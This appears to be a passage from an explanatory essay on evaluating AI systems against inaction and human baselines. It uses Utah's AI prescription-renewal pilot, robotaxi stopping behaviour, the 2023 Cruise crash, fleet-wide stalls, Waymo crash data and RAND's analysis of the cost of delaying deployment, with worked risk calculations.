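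Most AI devices reach the American market by another route, called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which often requires no new trial on patients. The new device is therefore compared with an older one rather than with no device. If nobody ever showed that the older device was better than nothing, the new one can meet this standard without anyone showing that it is.

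Comparing a new version only with the old one is reasonable for a tool that clearly works, such as a thermometer. It is riskier for prediction software. The second Epic model is much better than the first, but we can't tell from comparing them whether a hospital would be better off with neither.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that a 2024 law allows the state to suspend particular rules for a limited time so it can test a technology and report the results to its legislature. The company must first submit a detailed deployment and safety plan.

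The pilot's conditions limit what the AI can do:

- It covers 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).
- It can renew only drugs that the patient already takes, for 30 to 90 days, and no controlled substances, as The AI Institute for Gastroenterology's *Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* reports.
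- It checks the patient's identity and looks for reasons why the drug might be unsafe. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) adds that it passes uncertain cases to a human clinician.
- Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients.

These conditions make abstention fairly safe. If the AI declines to renew a prescription, a clinician takes over, so the main loss is a delay. Limiting the pilot to existing prescriptions also helps, because a prescriber has already judged the drug suitable, although the patient's health may have changed since then.

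If doctors found no serious errors in the review of 250 patients, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, using the usual statistical rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases. The review can detect a system that fails often, but it can't show whether the AI makes 4 serious errors per 1,000 renewals or only 1. Utah therefore also needs to monitor what happens to patients after the review ends.

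In May 2026 Utah considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's health record before renewing a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out the advantages of having the record, then compares them with the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is sensible, because if doctors often renew drugs without a full record, requiring one would hold the AI to a higher standard than the people it replaces. A higher standard may still be justified, because a doctor may remember the patient and one fault in the AI could affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

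### A doctor or no care

Whether such a system clears the bar depends on who uses it. Suppose the AI makes 4 harmful renewals per 1,000 requests and doctors make 3. Where doctors answer every request on time, using the AI causes one extra harmful renewal per 1,000 requests. Suppose that in another area no doctor is available, and without the AI, 100 of every 1,000 patients go without their medicine for a while. If each gap in treatment does a tenth as much harm as a harmful renewal, those gaps do as much harm as 10 harmful renewals, 6 more than the AI would make.

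A statewide pilot has both sorts of patient. If s is the share who would have had a doctor, the AI's average advantage per 1,000 requests, measured in harmful renewals, is

6 × (1 − s) − 1 × s = 6 − 7s

The AI is better on average if s is below about 86%, but patients who had a doctor are still worse off, and the average doesn't show this. A regulator could keep most of the benefit by limiting automatic renewal to people who can't get a timely appointment, although checking this would take some effort. Alternatively, it could require the AI to match doctors before anyone may use it, which would protect patients who have a doctor but leave those without one missing doses.

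The share of patients who have a doctor to fall back on can also change. If clinics respond to automatic renewals by cutting the staff who handle requests, that share will fall, and the AI will look better without having improved. Evaluators should therefore record how long patients waited and how many ran out of medicine before clinics adopted the system.

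## Judging self-driving cars against stopping and against not deploying them

Doing nothing can mean two things for a self-driving car. During a trip, it means stopping. When a company or regulator is deciding whether to put the car on public roads, it means that people keep driving and some of them crash.

Counting only crashes would give a parked car a perfect score, even though it carries nobody and the people it might have carried still have to travel somehow. Researchers therefore usually divide crashes by miles driven. A parked car's rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so staying parked no longer earns a good score. But crash rates still leave out much of the harm from stopping in the wrong place, since a car that halts in front of an ambulance may have no crash to report.

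### Where a car should stop

For a moving car, doing nothing literally means releasing the controls, so penalties measured against inaction work badly on a highway. Engineers instead design the car to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, when it cannot continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering association SAE International defines levels of driving automation. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 the driving system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself (Stanford CIS, 2022). Robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no human driver but work only in certain places and conditions.

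The car's software typically goes through four steps:

1. It detects a reason to end the trip, such as a broken sensor, a crash or weather it can't handle.
2. It works out what the car can still do, such as steer or detect traffic alongside.
3. It picks a stopping place that the car can reach in that state.
4. It drives there, stops, turns on the hazard lights and contacts the company's remote staff.

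Where a self-driving vehicle should stop depends on the fault and the road. BSI, the British standards body, gives two examples in its definition *Minimal risk condition*. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might halt immediately. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, also bases the choice on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

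Some invented numbers show how the choice can change. Suppose that help takes 20 minutes to arrive. A car stopped in a highway lane has a 0.1% chance per minute of another vehicle hitting it, or about 2% in total, while on the hard shoulder the total is 0.2%. Pulling over has its own risk, which depends on the fault:

| Fault | Risk of pulling over | Total risk if it pulls over | Total risk if it stops in its lane |
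|---|---|---|---|
| Minor sensor fault | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Can't detect traffic alongside | 5% | 5.2% | 2% |

The car should pull over with the minor fault and stop in its lane with the serious one. On a quiet street, where stopping in the lane might carry a total risk of only 0.2%, it should stop at once in both cases. These totals don't include the effect on people stuck behind the car.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

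### The Cruise crash

Koopman writes about a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath.

| Time after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over |
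| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to its cameras |
| 5.8 seconds | A slipping wheel triggers another stop |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the slipping wheel, it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

In an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent found that two mistakes led to the second movement. First, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar could hardly detect her, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. Second, the car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong.

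Staying still would clearly have been better. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test drives would be unlikely to reveal a fault that rare.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff, who connected about three seconds after it began to pull over. Waiting would have been very valuable because it kept other options open. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because the public was angry about robotaxis blocking traffic. If so, criticism of those harmful stops helped cause the harm this car did by pulling over.

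Judgments of the crash also depend on which driver the car is compared with. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on. By that standard, the car's behavior was acceptable before the impact and unacceptable afterwards. Koopman objects that Exponent's report keeps changing its standard, from a highly skilled robot to an inexperienced one to an ordinary human. According to Koopman, the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Few people could react that fast, but companies often cite fast reactions as a reason to trust computers with driving.

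### Cars that wait too long

A car can also stop when nothing is wrong with it. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem". A robot crossing a crowded room predicts where each person might walk. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead they extend, until people's possible paths cover the whole floor. Every route then seems too dangerous, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

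More accurate predictions sound like the obvious solution, but Trautman and Krause argued that a robot can freeze in a dense crowd even if it predicts each person's movements very well. What it leaves out is that people make room for one another, and for robots. Their method therefore predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's:

probability of a set of paths ∝ (probability of each path by itself, multiplied together) × (a factor close to 0 if any two paths nearly collide)

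Suppose five people are near the robot's route, and each has a 2% chance of moving into its path. If the robot assumes that nobody will make room, the chance of a collision is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If its limit for collision risk is 1%, it freezes. But if people fail to make room only once in a hundred such encounters, the risk is about 5 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.1%, and the robot can go.

In a 2013 follow-up, Trautman and colleagues ran 488 trials in a real crowd. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative one, so its extra caution didn't make the robot safer. Cars need a much stricter limit than 1%, though. A planner that relies too much on cooperation would also be dangerous, because a pedestrian looking at a phone may not make room.

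Asking a human for help usually gets a single hesitant car moving again, but it works much less well when hundreds of cars hesitate at once.

### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, a robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo, quoted in a Stanford CIS analysis, said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but that a backlog of requests delayed the replies. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reported that cars stalled in intersections and blocked main roads. At least one city official said that the cars got in the way of emergency vehicles.

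In an invented example, ten remote workers each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. If the fleet normally sends 200 requests an hour, cars seldom wait long. If 700 cars ask for help within a few minutes, clearing the queue takes 70 minutes, and the average wait is 35 minutes. Each car is making the same cautious choice as on any other day, but the workers can't serve them all promptly. Some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order.

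Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then updated the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so they could handle dark traffic signals more decisively. The update should help in the next power cut, but perhaps not in other kinds of emergency. In a news report carried by LexisNexis (2025), Koopman says an earthquake would have been a real problem. Koopman and another safety researcher, Missy Cummings, want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

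In a similar stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in live traffic, including on elevated roads. AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu gives the number as 100 or more. Police found no injuries and provisionally blamed a system fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). However, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

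凤凰网科技 says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk stop. That explanation is plausible, but FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still hadn't explained the cause publicly. The service resumed in outlying parts of Wuhan in August, after four months. A draft Chinese safety standard would require cars' onboard systems to handle a lost connection without relying on remote staff.

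Testing cars one at a time can't reveal this kind of failure. Stopping could easily be the most dangerous choice for a hundred cars on a ring road, even though it may be the safest for one car on a quiet street. A regulator could ask a company to simulate losing its network, its remote staff or the city's electricity, then report where the cars would stop and how long it would take to clear them.

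### Blocking emergency vehicles

A badly placed stop does the most harm when someone else is in a hurry. In July 2026 the US federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless cars about a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that these are rare edge cases. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), the letter was aimed mainly at Waymo, which then ran driverless cars in 11 US cities.

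If the robotaxi had never been deployed, an ambulance might have met an empty lane or a human driver. A human can get in the way too, but can usually understand a shouted instruction to move. A robotaxi may need to reverse or drive onto a kerb instead of stopping, and remote staff may have to approve the move. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey (2026) said that companies' standards and qualifications for these staff vary widely.

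States have begun to set limits. Texas introduced licensing and required emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026). Thirty minutes is a very long time for someone having a heart attack, so a company could avoid this penalty and still do serious harm. Publishing every delay, however short, would give evaluators a much better measure.

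### What the law compares a car with

Whether to deploy a car is a separate decision, and countries set different bars for it. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second aim compares deploying the cars with not deploying them.

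The two aims can lead to different conclusions. Suppose average drivers cause 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and careful, competent ones cause 0.6. An automated car that causes 0.9 would be worse than a careful driver, but it would save lives if it replaced average drivers. It would increase deaths if it replaced only careful drivers.

The car could also increase deaths by replacing buses. Suppose half its miles replace average driving and the other half replace bus travel at 0.1 deaths per 100 million passenger miles. Without the car, those trips would cause an average of 0.65 deaths per 100 million miles, which is less than the car's 0.9. Driving empty between passengers would add risk. An evaluator therefore needs to know how people would have travelled without the car, as well as how well it drives.

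The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They offer an example target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, or 0.33 per 100 million. This is a little over a quarter of the 1.2 for average drivers in the example above, so a car could be much safer than the average American driver and still miss the target.

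The 2026 UN regulation on automated driving also uses a competent and careful human driver as its reference. It requires the manufacturer to provide a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A safety case can cover dangers that haven't yet caused a crash. But somebody still has to decide how a competent and careful driver would behave, and there is no crash database for such drivers.

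American federal law does not generally require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls. Many of those standards assume a human driver. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains that brake tests specify how hard to press a pedal, which makes little sense for a car without one. NHTSA has announced work on standards for automated vehicles. Some states add their own conditions, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the 2023 crash.

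The American approach lets companies collect evidence on real roads sooner, but it can expose the public to a fault before anyone has found it. Approval in advance protects the public better from such faults, but it can keep a useful car off the road. Both approaches need good evidence on how the cars compare with human drivers.

### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo. Its latest comparison covers about 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through the end of June 2026. The comparison estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts all of Waymo's crashes, including those that were somebody else's fault.

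| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 55 (95%) | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any airbag deployed | 357 (82%) | about 435 | about 78 |
| Any injury | 841 (82%) | about 1,026 | about 185 |

The last two columns are approximate because they are derived from the published differences and percentages. By these figures, the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out the difference in injury crashes. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less often than average drivers on the roads where they operate.

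The company did this analysis itself, but other evidence supports its findings. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

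Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an exception in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human one. Waymo opened its public service there only in 2025, so it probably drove few miles in the city during the study, and the result may be due to chance or early problems. But it shows that a good average across cities doesn't guarantee a good result in each of them.

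Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with the newest human-driven cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains only a small part of the difference.

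Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, reasonably objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that in an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's reduction was 80% for crashes with any reported injury but 55% for crashes reported to the police. Both reductions are large, but a single percentage can hide how much the result depends on which crashes are counted.

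Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results therefore can't show how the cars would do on an icy rural road, and they don't cover other companies' cars. The average driver may also be the wrong comparison, because many robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or an Uber, and professional drivers might crash more or less often than average.

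Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. That number is too small to reliably distinguish a slightly safer car from a slightly more dangerous one. Injury crashes are much more common, though, and Waymo's lower rate of them makes it likely that its cars also cause fewer deaths.

### The cost of waiting

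Delaying self-driving cars that are better than human drivers but far from perfect can lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND made this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared three policies, which allowed automated cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Across 500 possible futures, with different assumptions about how quickly the cars spread and improve, the 10% policy nearly always saved more lives. In some futures, waiting for nearly perfect cars led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades.

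A simple calculation shows why. Suppose automated cars could take over 300 billion miles of driving a year, which is a little under a tenth of the US total. The US death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.2, human drivers would cause

300 billion ÷ 100 million × 1.2 = 3,600 deaths a year

Self-driving cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would cause 2,880 deaths a year instead of 3,600, saving 720 lives. If a regulator waited five years for cars that were 80% safer, the delay would lead to 3,600 avoidable deaths, or 720 a year. This assumes that deploying the first cars early wouldn't change when the safer ones arrive. If early use helps companies improve their cars, waiting would also delay the safer ones and lead to even more avoidable deaths.

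The conclusion assumes that the first self-driving cars are safer than the drivers they replace, that they keep improving, and that the public keeps accepting them. Each assumption faces serious objections, but not all of those objections support waiting for near perfection.

### Trust and uneven risk

The assumption about public trust may be the weakest. A terrible crash could lead to a ban that also delays the better cars. Cruise stopped its driverless service after one crash, partly because regulators accused it of withholding the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

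Early deployment could do more harm than good if it led to a loss of trust. On the earlier numbers, it saves 3,600 lives over five years, and cars that are 80% safer save 2,880 lives a year. If early deployment provoked a ban that delayed the safer cars by two years, 5,760 people would die who would otherwise have been saved. The losses would equal the gains at a delay of 15 months (3,600 ÷ 2,880 = 1.25 years). If the chance of a two-year ban is below 62.5%, early deployment still saves lives on average.

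People may overreact to deaths from automated cars because of omission bias, since leaving human drivers on the road feels like doing nothing. But if the reaction is predictable, a regulator has to plan for it even if it is unreasonable. Honest reporting probably helps more than delaying deployment would, because even a car that is 90% safer than a human driver will eventually kill someone.

The risk is also uneven. A careful driver with a death rate of 0.6 per 100 million miles would be less safe in a car with a rate of 0.96, even though that car is 20% safer than average. Pedestrians and cyclists share the risk without choosing to ride in the cars.

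A net saving of 720 lives can include deaths that the cars cause, just as the treatment that cured most patients killed some. If none of the 2,880 people who die each year would have died in crashes with human drivers, the cars save 3,600 people and kill 2,880 others. Some of the 2,880 probably would have, since automated cars avoid some types of crash more than others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises a study of 56.7 million Waymo miles in which the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

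This doesn't justify rejecting a large reduction in deaths, but it does give regulators a reason to check results for pedestrians, cyclists and individual neighbourhoods, and to require fixes when one group does worse. Regulators could also let careful drivers keep driving themselves, so they aren't forced to accept a higher risk.

### Proving a small improvement

The most difficult objection is that nobody may know whether a new car is 20% safer. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated the mileage needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, and its true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of such a good result is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

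n = 3.0 ÷ r, or about 275 million miles

Even with no fatalities, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles before we could conclude with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Showing that a car is 20% better is much harder, because the evaluator has to distinguish two similar rates. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take about 11 billion miles, for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The same 100 cars would need 500 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet is far larger. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that it had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, and the total reached about 271 million six months later. At that pace, reaching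 11 billion would still take more than 50 years.

The two RAND papers therefore support different choices. In the example above, waiting for proof of a 20% improvement could mean 720 more deaths a year, but deploying without proof could add as many if the cars turn out to be 20% worse. A test fleet can't establish which is true, while a fleet that drove 300 billion miles a year would cover the 11 billion needed in about two weeks.

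Expanding in stages is a sensible compromise. Suppose a regulator first allows 1 billion miles, in which human drivers would cause about 12 deaths. Self-driving cars that were 20% worse would cause about 14. Nobody could reliably detect that difference, but missing it would lead to only two or three extra deaths on average. Cars that were three times as deadly would cause about 36 deaths, and the regulator would notice long before the end of the stage. Only small total harms can go undetected in a small fleet, so the regulator can expand the fleet as evidence accumulates.

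Less serious crashes can give an earlier warning because they are far more common than deaths, but a car could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people. Developers can look for such faults in simulations and closed-track tests before the cars drive on public roads. For example, they could place a dummy under a stationary car and check that the car stays still.
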